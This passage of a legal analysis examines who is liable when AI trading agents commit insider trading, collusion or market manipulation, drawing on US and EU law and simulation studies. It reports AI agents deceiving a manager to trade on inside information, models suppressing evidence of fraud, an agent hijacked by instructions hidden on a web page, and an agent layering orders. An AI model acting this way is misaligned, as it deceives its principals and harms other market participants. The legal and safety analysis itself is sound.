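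The duty to guard inside information is the regulator's best alternative. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act requires investment advisers to maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent misuse of that information, and brokers have a similar duty under the Exchange Act. The SEC can bring a case under either provision without proving that anyone traded illegally. It could ask why the software that received Sally's messages could also place orders. A firm using a three-agent team like the one Onyame and colleagues tested could put a barrier between the agent that gathers information and the one that trades, much as a bank separates its merger advisers from its traders.

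### Whether an agent can betray its principal

A firm in WhiteStone's position might also try to use the adverse-interest exception. Agency law generally treats what an agent knows as known to the principal, the person or company the agent acts for. The exception covers an agent who acts against the principal. A bookkeeper who steals from her employer will not tell the employer about it, so it would be unfair to treat the employer as having known.

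Courts keep the exception narrow because otherwise almost any company could disown almost any fraud. New York's highest court considered it in Kirschner v. KPMG (2010), which followed the collapse of the broker Refco. Refco's executives had hidden hundreds of millions of dollars in losses, and a trustee for its creditors wanted to sue the auditors and banks that had allegedly helped. The court held that the exception applies only when the agent has totally abandoned the principal's interests. A fraud that keeps the company in business does not qualify, even if it later ruins the company.

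This closely resembles Alpha's reasoning, which weighed the risk of insider trading against the survival of WhiteStone. The trade made money for the firm and nobody else. Alpha did deceive Amy, but most employees who break the law for their company also hide it from someone there, and this alone does not make them disloyal in the required sense. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) similarly found that most of the 16 models it tested suppressed evidence of fraud to protect the company's profit. Models that behave this way are a danger to the public, but their loyalty to the firm defeats the exception.

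A principal also generally loses the exception if it learns of the misconduct and knowingly keeps the benefit, so WhiteStone would have to give up the profit once it found the tip. Courts may also refuse the exception against innocent outsiders who relied on the agent. In a 2015 case about ChinaCast, an education company, a federal appeals court attributed the chief executive's fraud to the company even though he had been looting it, because investors had relied on him to speak for the company. People who read the posts that Byrd's agent published in a firm's name might well have relied on the agent in the same way, but the people who sold shares to Alpha on an anonymous exchange had not.

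All this assumes that software can be a legal agent, which it cannot be under traditional US law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law by judges and scholars, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, Alpha has no knowledge that a court could attribute to WhiteStone, so WhiteStone needs no exception. A court that adopted Quoine's argument and treated a program as a legal agent would presumably have to accept the exception along with the general rule.

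Even then, it is hard to say what would count as a program acting for itself. Alpha has no bank account and cannot spend the profit. Shkolnikov tried to separate the models' interests from Alpha's by telling them that Alpha's gains did not belong to them and that he would score their own performance separately. When the score conflicted with Alpha's profit, Gemma's preferences moved towards the score by about 5 percentage points and Qwen's by about 8, in a test he describes as exploratory. A trading agent might likewise pursue its reward at its owner's expense. But a developer or a firm chose the reward, and a firm that designed a bad one would have little basis for claiming that the agent had betrayed it.

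The exception makes most sense when an outsider has taken control of the agent. If the agent followed instructions that an attacker had hidden on a web page and bought shares the attacker was selling, it would be serving the attacker, and the firm would be the victim. A court could reach the same result without the exception by treating the agent as the tool of the attacker, who in this case is a person with a guilty mind.

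In Apollo's scenario there may be no such person. After OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction, Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* whether anything could substitute for scienter if nobody is behind a financial crime. One substitute would be to attribute the program's apparent intent to the firm. This would give firms a strong reason to control what their agents read, but it would also make a firm guilty of fraud based on text that may not explain the trade. For a single unexpected purchase, a penalty for poor controls and an order to return the profit would be fairer, although US law can reliably provide only the penalty.

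## The Wharton simulations: agents that move prices together without agreeing to

WhiteStone's agent worked for a single firm. When rival firms each deploy a learning agent, the agents can earn profits like a cartel's, even though nobody at any of the firms has spoken to a competitor. Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology showed this in simulated markets. Their 2025 paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, defines collusion by what traders do and earn, regardless of what anyone intended. Courts define it differently, which causes most of the legal difficulty.

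### The simulated market

In each round, the market trades a new contract that expires at the end of the round, much like an option on its last day. Four kinds of trader take part:

- Informed speculators, such as hedge funds, know what the contract will pay.
- Noise traders buy or sell at random.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore the news, buying when the price is below the contract's usual value and selling when it is above.
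- A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders and sets a price that limits both its own holdings and its pricing errors.

Suppose a contract usually pays $100, two speculators know that this one will pay $112, and every ten contracts they buy raise the price by $1.

| Contracts bought | Price | First speculator's profit | Second speculator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
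| 40 each (competition) | $108.00 | $160.00 | $160.00 |
| 30 each (cartel) | $106.00 | $180.00 | $180.00 |
| 45 and 30 (the first breaks ranks) | $107.50 | $202.50 | $135.00 |

Neither speculator can gain by changing its order alone when each buys 40 contracts. Both earn more at 30 each, but either could then earn still more by increasing its order alone. The study's measure of collusion is the share of the gap between competitive and cartel profits that the speculators capture. In this example, a profit of $175 each would score 0.75.

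The researchers replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a simpler relative of the deep Q-network in the Michigan experiments. Each program keeps a table of estimates, one for every combination of order size and situation. The situation consists of the last price, the last contract's payoff and the current contract's payoff. After each round, the program updates a single entry:

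new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The program usually places the order with the highest estimate. It also picks orders at random, often at first and eventually almost never. It cannot see its rival's orders and has no information about who else is trading. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped a run only when no program had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

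With little random trading and many information-insensitive investors, two programs scored about 0.75. The score fell at moderate levels of random trading and rose again at high levels. When the programs colluded more, prices contained less information about the contract's true value and random orders moved prices further.

A score of 0.75 meant profits only about 10 percent above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel of two would earn 12.5 percent more. Each program made about 54 units a round, almost all of it from the information-insensitive investors, who would have lost most of that money to competing speculators too.

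### Punishing a rival that breaks ranks

When random trading is low, the last price reveals roughly how much the programs bought. The programs learn to place small orders after a moderate price move and large ones after a big move. If one program places a large order when the other places a small one, the price jumps, both place large orders in the next round, and both earn less. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy.

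The programs learn this strategy by trial and error rather than by reasoning. Early on, when most orders are random, large orders earn the most, so both programs come to favour them. They then compete away each other's profits, and their estimates of what large orders earn fall. Through occasional random choices, they find that small orders now earn more after a moderate price move. When both programs place small orders, the next price move is also moderate, so they keep placing them. After a big move, large orders still have the highest estimated profit, so the programs place those instead, which acts as the punishment.

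Dou and colleagues tested the explanation by forcing one trained program to place a larger order for a single round. That program earned more in that round at its rival's expense. In the next round both traded aggressively, which left both worse off. A large enough unexpected order from the noise traders set off the same reaction, even though neither program had deviated. When the researchers withheld the last price from the programs, the score fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the programs were coordinating through the price.

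### A learning bias that both agents share

When the volume of random trading is high, the programs can infer little from the last price about what a rival did, so punishment cannot work. They still place small orders, but for a different reason.

In the worked example, suppose the noise traders buy or sell 100 contracts with equal probability, while the rival buys 30. An order for 45 then loses $247.50 or earns $652.50, an average profit of $202.50. An order for 30 loses $120 or earns $480, an average of $180. The larger order earns more on average, but its results vary more. After a run of bad luck, the program's estimate for the larger order may drop so low that it stops placing such orders, and so never gets the results that would correct the estimate. If good luck pushes the estimate too high, the program keeps placing the order until the estimate comes back down.

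Both programs make this mistake, and each profits from the other's error. When the researchers forced one program to place a larger order, its rival did not react, and the first program went back to its small order in the next round even though the larger one had been profitable. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence". They acknowledge that the learning bias might not count as collusion by the standards of earlier research on pricing algorithms. They also warn that restricting an agent's memory, an obvious remedy for punishment strategies, could make the bias worse.

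### Bubbles at the expense of trend followers

Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) describes newer research in which informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who chase price trends. The underlying paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026), is by the same three researchers. It outlines a market with three main groups: trend followers, a few informed speculators, and arbitrageurs who trade against mispricing but have limited means to correct it.

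The speculators in this study are reinforcement learning agents with a planning module, which lets them anticipate how their orders will change later prices. According to Goldstein (2026) in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, when a security's true value rises, the agents learn to buy together and push the price well above that value. Trend followers then buy too, and the agents sell to them until the price returns to the true value. After a fall in value, the agents do the reverse. Agents using basic Q-learning did not behave this way.

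Dou gives two reasons why coordination is harder here than in the first study. Once a large bubble exists, each agent gains by selling before the others, and if no large bubble forms, it is difficult to punish whichever agent prevented it. The agents overcame both problems with a more elaborate set of price triggers. When trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that destabilised the market.

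*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), a separate mathematical paper, supports the basic idea. It extends an older theory about rational human speculators by deriving conditions under which learning agents amplify trend followers. The planning module's role may be the most important detail for liability. Firms choose whether to give an agent the ability to plan, so a firm that does can now expect a lawyer to ask whether anyone tested for bubbles.

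### How far the results carry over to real markets

Training in the first study took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. If a round lasted one second, the shortest run would take more than three years of trading days and the longest more than 8,000 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train agents in simulated markets before deploying them. That resolves the problem of time, but their two programs learned against each other from the start, whereas rival funds would train theirs separately. Punishments learned with one partner might not work with another. This is less of a problem for the learning bias, because each agent can acquire it alone.

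Newer methods may also learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that programs setting the prices of goods could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. In 36 percent of runs, the programs punished undercutting strongly enough to make a single round of it unprofitable. Frick's market was much easier to learn, though, with two identical firms and no random demand.

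The main experiments had only two speculators. When the researchers varied the number from two to nine, the score eventually declined as more joined. But in a larger group, even a low score could mean a worthwhile increase in profit, because competition among many traders leaves each of them so little. By the formula behind the worked example, nine speculators in a perfect cartel would each earn almost 2.8 times the competitive profit.

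The most serious objection is that every informed trader in the first study learns in the same way. Suppose a third speculator with the same information and a hand-written strategy joins the two that buy 30 contracts each. Its best order is also 30, which raises the price to $109 and halves each agent's profit to $90. Agents that punish would respond by trading aggressively, which would end the collusion. Agents with the learning bias might keep losing profit to the newcomer. A competent firm might also notice the bias by testing larger orders and seeing that they earn more.

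Goldstein argues that the results are credible because AI agents, unlike human volunteers, do not know whether they are in a laboratory. This is true, but it does not address the doubt about whether the simulated market is realistic. Researchers cannot yet settle that question with real trading data because they do not know which traders use which algorithms. Other simulations suggest that the result does not depend on this one design. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers, trained with deep reinforcement learning, settled on spreads above the competitive level.

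### Between cartel law and manipulation law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It can apply to financial markets, although the Supreme Court held in Credit Suisse v. Billing (2007) that securities regulation sometimes displaces it. The law requires an agreement, and parallel conduct alone does not prove one. Two rivals may lawfully watch each other's prices and compete less aggressively, as long as each decides independently.

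Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no collusion without an agreement. That is right under US cartel law, but it does not address the finding that other traders face worse prices.

This gap is harder to close than the one in the Michigan experiments. A manager who reads the logs of a manipulative agent and leaves it running may become reckless. If a manager instead learns from a Wharton agent's logs that it trades cautiously because its rival does, the manager has discovered only parallel conduct, which is lawful even when it is deliberate. That would change if the manager and the rival agreed not to retrain their agents.

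Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair methods of competition and does not always require an agreement. But in 1984 the Second Circuit stopped the commission from using it against parallel practices by makers of petrol additives. The court required evidence that the makers had an anticompetitive purpose or lacked an independent business reason for the practices. A fund that trained an agent to maximise its own profit would have an independent business reason.

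Manipulation law fits the first study no better, mainly because the agents' conduct is not manipulative. They place genuine orders in the direction their information supports, but trade less than they could. A fund that buys 30 contracts when it could have bought 40 sends no false signal, and no rule obliges it to buy more. A human trader who did this on purpose, acting alone, would not be manipulating the market either, so attributing the agent's apparent aims to its deployer would not establish manipulation.

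In the bubble study, by contrast, the lack of an agreement is no defence, because section 9(a)(2) of the Exchange Act, which forbids moving a price to induce others to trade, applies to a trader acting alone. Each agent's early purchases might look like an ordinary response to good news, but a person who planned to push the price past the asset's known value and sell to trend followers would probably violate the section. But no person had that purpose here. Under section 10(b), recklessness could be enough, and the planning module's forecasts might be evidence of it. If they showed trend followers buying at inflated prices, and an engineer read them and left the agent running, the SEC would have a reasonable case against the firm.

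The scheme would still be hard to detect, because each firm's records show only its own part of the bubble. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* concludes that a regulator needs statistics that follow prices from one period to the next. Brokers' duties to monitor for manipulation could help with bubbles but would do little against cautious trading that breaks no rule.

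### Agents from the same vendor

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data, or running the same model, may share their errors. Markets can correct mistakes more easily when they are independent, so a common vendor could make the learning bias more widespread. Agents from different vendors could also have this bias, since the Wharton programs shared only a learning method and kept separate tables.

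Buying from the same vendor is not in itself an agreement among the customers. In Gibson v. Cendyn (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, because the licences did not restrict how each hotel competed. The hotels could also ignore the software's recommendations. A trading agent places the order itself, which gives a plaintiff some basis for distinguishing the case, but each fund could still switch the agent off or replace it.

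In slides presented in 2023, Dou and colleagues connect the learning bias to a "hub-spoke conspiracy", in which competitors coordinate through a common partner. Legally, such a conspiracy requires more than a shared supplier. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), a cinema chain sent film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and proposed the same restrictions to each. The Supreme Court held that an agreement could be inferred because each distributor knew that the others had received the proposal and that the plan depended on their cooperation. A vendor would come close to this if it told several funds that its agent earned more when their rivals also used it, and the funds signed up on that basis.

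The vendor might go further and train one model on all its customers' private orders, rewarding it for their combined profit. That would be a cartel by design, and customers who knew would be in serious legal trouble. If the customers didn't know, it is less clear whom the vendor conspired with.

For bubbles, a common vendor matters mainly because it could know more than any one customer. If it hosted the agents, it might see several of them inflate the price of the same security and then sell it. But if the customers were innocent, the SEC would again have to argue that the vendor had manipulated the market through them.

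## Robinhood's agent accounts: responsibility placed on the user

The Wharton simulations concern trading firms, whose staff can test an agent before using it. Since May 27, 2026, individual customers of the US brokerage Robinhood have also been able to let an agent trade for them. Most of these customers have probably never tested a trading strategy, but Robinhood's terms make them responsible for whatever the agent does.

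### What the agent can see and do

In the original version, the customer connects an outside agent such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI models operate other companies' services. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that the customer adds a link to the AI application, logs in and opens a separate "agentic" account. The agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in the agentic one.

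Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the agent's early tools, which let it look up share prices, simulate an order to see any warnings, place an order and cancel one. Layering requires only placing and cancelling orders. The agent could not sell shares it didn't own, which limited the false offers it could make, but it could bid for shares and cancel the bids.

At the launch, Robinhood (2026) promised customers a notification of every trade and a button to disconnect the agent. Customers could preview orders before the agent placed them, or tell it to act without asking.

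On September 29, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, an in-app version for people who have never set up an agent. The customer picks a model from a menu and gives it instructions in plain English.

| | Outside agent | Robinhood Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the software around the model | The customer or another company | Robinhood |
| Approval of each trade | Not yet available to every customer in November | On by default, but the customer can switch it off |
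| Trading on a schedule | Depends on the agent | Announced as "coming soon" |

By November, agents could also trade options and cryptocurrency but not futures, according to the comparison site Finder. It reports more than $1.6 billion of trading across about 200,000 agentic accounts, or roughly $8,000 per account. The number of agentic accounts is small compared with Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers.

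Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that agents are "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood's own announcement counts uses of its tools, which include looking up a price. If every use had been a $10 trade, the agents would have passed $1.6 billion in less than a week. Mazzilli, in *What AI Trading Agents Are Up to on Robinhood*, also reports that customers use agents for both research and trading.

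There is less evidence about professional firms. In a 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, only 2 percent of their uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey is now old, and it covered the whole industry, not just trading.

### What the terms can and cannot do

Robinhood tells customers in its overview that "all investment decisions are yours" when an agent places orders, and that it is not responsible for the resulting losses. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* adds that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents.

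Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* has the clearest clause on market abuse. The agreement covered employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, and the customers' version may differ. It made testers solely responsible for obeying the bans on spoofing, layering and wash trading (trading with oneself to create a false impression of activity). If the agent did any of these things, the tester accepted full responsibility "regardless of whether you intended it". The clause was meant to protect Robinhood, but it is also good evidence that the company foresaw manipulation that no human intended.

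Such terms divide losses between Robinhood and the customer. A customer whose agent misreads an instruction and loses $3,000 will probably struggle to recover the money from Robinhood. The terms do not bind the SEC, the CFTC, the Justice Department or traders misled by a false order, because none of them agreed to the terms. Section 29(a) of the Exchange Act voids any term that waives compliance with the Act or with FINRA's rules, so Robinhood cannot contract out of its own duties as a broker.

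Husch Blackwell lawyers writing on LexBlog read the customer's promise to "assume all risk" as suggesting that the customer is responsible for any civil, regulatory or criminal violation by the AI. Robinhood may want that, but a contract cannot create a guilty state of mind, because agreeing to bear the consequences of whatever an agent does is not the same as intending all of it.

The terms could still help a regulator slightly. They tell customers to review account activity and check that the agent is working as intended. If the SEC had to show that a customer was negligent, it could cite this instruction as a description of ordinary care.

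### A customer who asked only for a return

Suppose a customer puts $5,000 into an agentic account, lets the agent trade without approval and types "earn the best return you can". The agent comes from a small software company and runs on a large AI company's model. It buys 200 shares of a thinly traded company at $7.00. It then bids for 100 more at each of $7.02, $7.06 and $7.10. Another buyer, seeing the demand, bids $7.12. The agent sells its 200 shares to that buyer for a $24 profit and cancels its own bids. It does this every day.

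An account this small could not move the price of Apple shares, but it could matter in a quiet market, as Mingran Wang's offers of 100 shares did.

The agent might also trade with itself. Several other brokers, including Public and eToro, let customers connect an agent, so one agent could sell a share through Robinhood while buying it through a second broker. Section 9(a)(1) of the Exchange Act prohibits such a trade if its purpose is to create a false appearance of active trading. An agent running two strategies that happened to trade with each other would not break this rule. Self-trades earn nothing directly, so an agent rewarded for profit would have reason to repeat them only if the extra volume attracted other buyers.

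The spoofing ban for futures and swaps does not apply to the user because the agent traded shares. The user's instruction to earn a return proves neither the purpose that section 9(a)(2) requires nor scienter under section 10(b).

The notifications might not help much either, because Robinhood promised one for every trade and the false bids never trade. A customer who read only the notifications would see a purchase followed by a profitable sale. The cancelled bids would appear in the account's list of orders, and a customer who studied that list for a week, understood what the bids were for and left the agent running would look reckless. A customer who had approved each bid and watched the agent cancel it might too. Switching off approval, which is meant as a safeguard, could therefore give the customer a better defence to a fraud charge.

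A customer who discovers the scheme also has to cancel the agent's open orders, because pausing the agent in the test version only prevented new ones. If the customer knowingly left the false bids open, that human decision would be much easier to connect with intent.

If the SEC could prove only negligence, it might use section 17(a)(3), since the scheme ended in a sale. It would then have to persuade a court that an ordinary investor should have recognised layering in a list of orders, which seems a lot to expect.

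If the customer is innocent, there is probably no fraud for Robinhood to have aided. The SEC could more easily bring a case over inadequate controls, as it did against Knight. Robinhood's statement that it does not monitor the agents would not be a defence, because a broker's duties cover every order it sends to market, whether a person or an agent chose it.

Robinhood may also have better evidence than most brokers. At the launch it told customers that its support staff could compare a customer's instructions to an agent with what the agent did. During the employee test it kept every prompt, response and action, partly to monitor compliance. A broker with such records could discover that an agent was layering even though the customer had asked for nothing improper. If an employee noticed this and let the agent continue, the SEC could argue that Robinhood was reckless. But if the agent traded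 with itself through two brokers, each broker would see only one side of the wash trade.

The case against the company that built the agent would depend on what the company knew, as the case against Thakkar did. The customer's innocence would make that case harder to bring.

Robinhood is largely the builder of the agent in its own app. The test agreement calls the product a "first-party experience" that combines another company's model with Robinhood's tools, skills and memory, but the public page describes a "third-party AI agent" that Robinhood does not control. The public description is fair for an agent the customer brings, but much less fair for one whose tools Robinhood wrote and could restrict, for example by limiting how often it cancels orders. A court would probably care more about what Robinhood could change than about what it calls the agent.

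Robinhood also maintains that hosting agents is not financial advice. Roberts reports that the company compares an agent's suggestions and actions to a customer asking the internet or a friend. The comparison fits the suggestions but not the actions, since a friend does not normally place the order. The Husch Blackwell lawyers consider it unsettled whether an agent gives investment advice in the legal sense and, if so, which company is the adviser. Treating one of the companies as an adviser would mainly protect the customer and would do less for the buyer who paid $7.12.

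The case against the model developer would also depend on what it knew. The orders and cancellations may well have passed through its servers. In the employee test, Robinhood sent this information to Anthropic, whose model powered the agent, under a contract that let Anthropic use it only to provide the service. Such a limit protects customers' privacy, but it also makes the developer's staff less likely to study the trading and discover the layering.

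If nobody noticed the pattern, the SEC's best case is therefore probably against Robinhood, whose terms disclaim responsibility most firmly. That case depends on a fault in Robinhood's controls. If those controls were reasonable but failed to catch a small scheme, the SEC might have no case against anyone.

### What US officials have said

Official statements in the US have mostly concerned regulated firms. The CFTC (2024) staff advisory on AI was addressed to companies and people registered with the agency. These include futures exchanges and brokers, but not private users or, usually, developers of general models.

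In May 2026 the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, indicated that the agency might go further and write rules for AI in higher-risk uses such as trading and financial advice. WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that the CFTC was already meeting firms that wanted to build AI models into advisory software and exchange systems. Selig expected many new tools that let people develop trading strategies by chatting. *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon* (Corso, 2026) reports that the possible rules concerned exchanges and other regulated entities. Such rules would not cover the small software company in the example unless it had to register.

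The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, made the broadest statement about responsibility in a speech that month, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (Atkins, 2026). He said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". Read literally, this would make a firm answerable for an agent's manipulation whatever its staff knew, which goes well beyond section 10(b). But Atkins was giving a personal view, and a speech cannot remove a statute's scienter requirement. He also did not explain who deploys an agent when a customer gives the instructions and a broker hosts it.

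According to Finder, FINRA's 2026 oversight report identified agents acting without human validation as a risk that member firms should manage. That puts some of the burden back on brokers such as Robinhood, but they cannot tell from this warning alone when they must require a customer's approval.

In a June 23 letter to Atkins, seven House Democrats asked what liability AI developers bear when their agents trade for private investors, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They also asked whether the SEC had approved any of these products, and whether similar agents might trade as a herd or manipulate the market. The letter urged the SEC to return to the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which the agency withdrew in 2025.

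The letter contained 13 questions, the last of which was whether the SEC's existing powers are sufficient or Congress needs to legislate. It requested answers by July 31. Two weeks after the deadline, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public response, and none appears to have followed.

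## The EU Market Abuse Regulation: liability without proof of intent

If the Robinhood customer in the earlier example had traded a share listed in Frankfurt, the customer's state of mind would have mattered much less. The main EU law in this area is *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), usually known as the Market Abuse Regulation. Under this regulation, the legality of most orders depends on the signals they send to other traders. It also applies wherever the trader is, so a firm in Chicago can break it when trading European shares.

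### What Article 12 prohibits

Article 15 bans market manipulation and attempts at it, and Article 12 defines the term. The broadest part of the definition covers any transaction, order or other behaviour which "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. It also covers behaviour that secures, or is likely to secure, a price at an abnormal or artificial level. A regulator does not have to show that anyone meant to mislead the market, or that anyone was misled.

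Other parts of the definition still depend on what somebody knew.

| Provision | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12(1)(a) | Orders, trades or other behaviour that send misleading signals or secure an artificial price | None stated |
| Article 12(1)(b) | Orders, trades or other behaviour that affect a price and use a fictitious device or other deception | None stated, though a deception usually has a deceiver |
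| Article 12(1)(c) | Spreading false or misleading information | The person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false or misleading |
| Article 12(1)(d), first part | Supplying false information for a benchmark | The same |
| Article 12(1)(d), second part | Any other behaviour that manipulates a benchmark's calculation | None stated |

"Ought to have known" is close to negligence, so even the parts that ask about knowledge require less than scienter.

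Article 12(2) lists examples of manipulation, several of which fit agents described above. One is buying or selling at the close in a way that misleads investors who rely on closing prices, as Athena did. Another is voicing an opinion about a share in the media while holding an undisclosed position in it, and then profiting from the effect on the price. The posts from Byrd's agent would probably qualify if its owner counted as the person voicing the opinion.

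The example written with algorithms in mind covers placing, changing or cancelling orders, including through "algorithmic and high-frequency trading strategies". The orders must have one of the effects in Article 12(1)(a) or (b), and must do at least one of three things, or be likely to:

- disrupt or delay the venue's trading system
- make genuine orders harder for others to identify, for instance by overloading the order book
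- create a misleading signal, in particular by starting or worsening a trend.

The last of these nearly describes the Wharton agents that inflated bubbles. The agents that merely traded cautiously are harder to match to any of them, because their orders were genuine and started no trend.

To use the defence to an accusation under Article 12(1)(a), a trader must prove both that there were legitimate reasons for the order and that it conformed with an accepted market practice. Under Article 13, only a national regulator can accept a practice, after weighing factors such as its transparency and effect on liquidity. Most accepted practices have been contracts under which a broker supports trading in a company's shares, so the defence is of little use to a firm whose agent has learned to layer orders.

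### What the UK regulator had to prove

Before the Regulation began to apply in 2016, the UK already had a test based on effects in section 118(5) of the Financial Services and Markets Act, which implemented an earlier EU directive. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used this test against Michael Coscia in July 2013, more than two years before his conviction in Chicago. Since leaving the EU, the UK has applied its own version of the Regulation.

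The FCA's *Final Notice* (2013) concerns six weeks of Coscia's trading on ICE, which the US charges did not cover. In one example, his software bid for 17 Brent crude contracts at $115.86, then offered 261 contracts in three orders at prices just above that. Sellers lowered their prices, the bid filled, and the software cancelled the offers about 30 milliseconds later. It then did the reverse to sell the 17 contracts at $115.88, making $340 in less than a second.

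The FCA found a breach because the large orders gave a false impression of supply and demand. It relied on how the software worked and on trading data. For example, 0.1 percent of the large Brent orders filled completely, compared with 44.5 percent of the small ones. The FCA also found that Coscia had acted deliberately, but this mattered mainly for the penalty and was not needed to establish the breach. It set the penalty at his profit with interest plus three times the profit, and he paid $903,176 after a discount for settling early.

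Coscia settled, so no court examined the FCA's reasoning, but *The Financial Conduct Authority v Da Vinci Invest Ltd* (2015) went to a full trial in the High Court. Da Vinci, a small fund manager, had let three traders in Budapest use its money and trading account in return for half the profits. They layered orders in UK shares through contracts that pay out the change in a share's price. Each time they requested one, the broker's system automatically placed a matching order for the shares themselves.

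The FCA's evidence was almost entirely statistical. Its investigator found 766 bursts of at least 75 orders in Da Vinci's trading in 2010, and analysed a random sample of these and of the traders' later activity. The share price nearly always rose and fell with the traders' orders. They cancelled about eight large orders for every one they executed, but executed about three small orders for every one they cancelled. They traded with themselves 18 times in one 38-minute burst. The traders said that an algorithm downloaded from the internet had generated their trading signals, but they had deleted it when the regulator intervened.

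Da Vinci argued that a company could not commit market abuse unless its directors had known about the trading. Mr Justice Snowden rejected this, holding that section 118 required no mental element because it referred to what people did and the impression this was likely to give others. He also attributed the traders' behaviour to Da Vinci because they had acted on its behalf, even though they were not employees. Otherwise, he wrote, the law would reward managers for "paying as little attention as possible" to their traders or automated systems.

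That passage also mentions computer programs that employees design or operate, so it is the closest either country's case law comes to an answer for trading agents. The court did not need it to decide the case, since three people had placed the orders, but its reasoning applies well to agents. The Regulation defines a person as a natural or legal person, so an agent cannot breach it, and a regulator would have to treat the agent's orders as those of the firm that deployed it. Snowden relied on the fact that the account, credit, profits and losses were all Da Vinci's, and they would normally be the firm's when it runs an agent.

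The same is true of a private user, so the customer who asked only for a return, and probably committed no fraud in the US, could be liable for market abuse under a test like this one. UK law, however, ruled out a penalty for anyone who reasonably believed that the behaviour was not market abuse, or who had taken all reasonable precautions to avoid it. Da Vinci could not use this defence because its managing director had made no inquiries into the traders' backgrounds and the firm monitored only their profits and trading limits. Snowden held that a reasonable belief requires some thought about whether the behaviour is abusive, so the defence would also fail for a customer who never looked at the agent's orders.

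### When nobody meant the signal

In both UK cases, people had planned the manipulation. The definition no longer required purpose, but Snowden still used the traders' purpose as evidence that their orders were misleading. The orders sent a false signal because the traders did not want to buy or sell what they appeared to want. This leaves open what would make an agent's order misleading if nobody had any purpose for it.

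The best answer is probably to look at what the agent would do if someone tried to trade with it. Simulations like those suggested for a learned version of Coscia's software could show whether the agent cancels large offers once anyone fills part of them. If it does, the offers suggest a willingness to sell that does not exist. Under Article 12, unlike under the US spoofing ban, such evidence about the agent bears directly on the main issue of whether the signal was false.

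The agents in the Michigan experiments are an easier case. They bought at inflated prices, which pushed the benchmark to a level it would not otherwise have reached, and a regulator could call that level artificial. The last part of Article 12(1)(d) may also apply if the benchmark is published, although a firm could argue that "manipulates" implies a purpose.

### Penalties, and the people behind a company

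The EU treats intentional manipulation separately, under *Directive 2014/57/EU* (2014). The directive requires countries to make insider dealing a crime "at least in serious cases and when committed intentionally", and its *Article 5 Market manipulation* uses the same words for market manipulation. Article 5 also leaves out orders that are only "likely" to mislead.

| | Market Abuse Regulation | Criminal directive |
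|---|---|---|
| State of mind for misleading orders | None stated | Intention |
| Misleading signals | Given or likely | Given |
| Individuals | Maximum fine of at least €5 million | Maximum prison term of at least four years |
| Companies | Maximum fine of at least €15 million or 15 percent of annual turnover | Fines, and possibly measures such as a ban on doing business |

These figures are the lowest maximums a country may set, and actual penalties can be far smaller. The Regulation also requires countries to allow fines of at least three times the profit, and regulators can order a firm to give up the profit. When setting a penalty, they consider how responsible the person was. National law can also make penalties depend on fault. Germany, for example, fines market manipulation only if it was intentional or grossly careless. A firm whose agent layered orders despite thorough testing might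 therefore have broken Article 12 in Germany without facing a fine.

When a company commits manipulation, Article 12(4) extends liability, subject to national law, to the individuals who "participate in the decision to carry out activities" for the company. This covers a trader who chooses an order or a manager who approves a strategy. An engineer who set an agent's profit reward took part in the decision to deploy it but not in any decision to layer orders, and the text does not specify which decision counts.

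The criminal directive is closer to US law. A company is liable if someone in a leading position commits the offence for its benefit, or fails to supervise a subordinate who does. Either way, a human must have committed an intentional offence, so a company whose trading agent acted alone would probably escape prosecution.

### Inside information and the Spector presumption

The Regulation defines insider dealing as possessing inside information and using it to trade. Proving use would be difficult if a regulator had to show what a trader was thinking. The European Court of Justice removed most of that difficulty in *Spector Photo Group NV and Chris Van Raemdonck* (2009). Spector, a Belgian company, had bought its own shares for an employee option scheme shortly before publishing news that raised their price. The Belgian regulator fined the company €80,000 and Van Raemdonck, one of its managers,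 €20,000.

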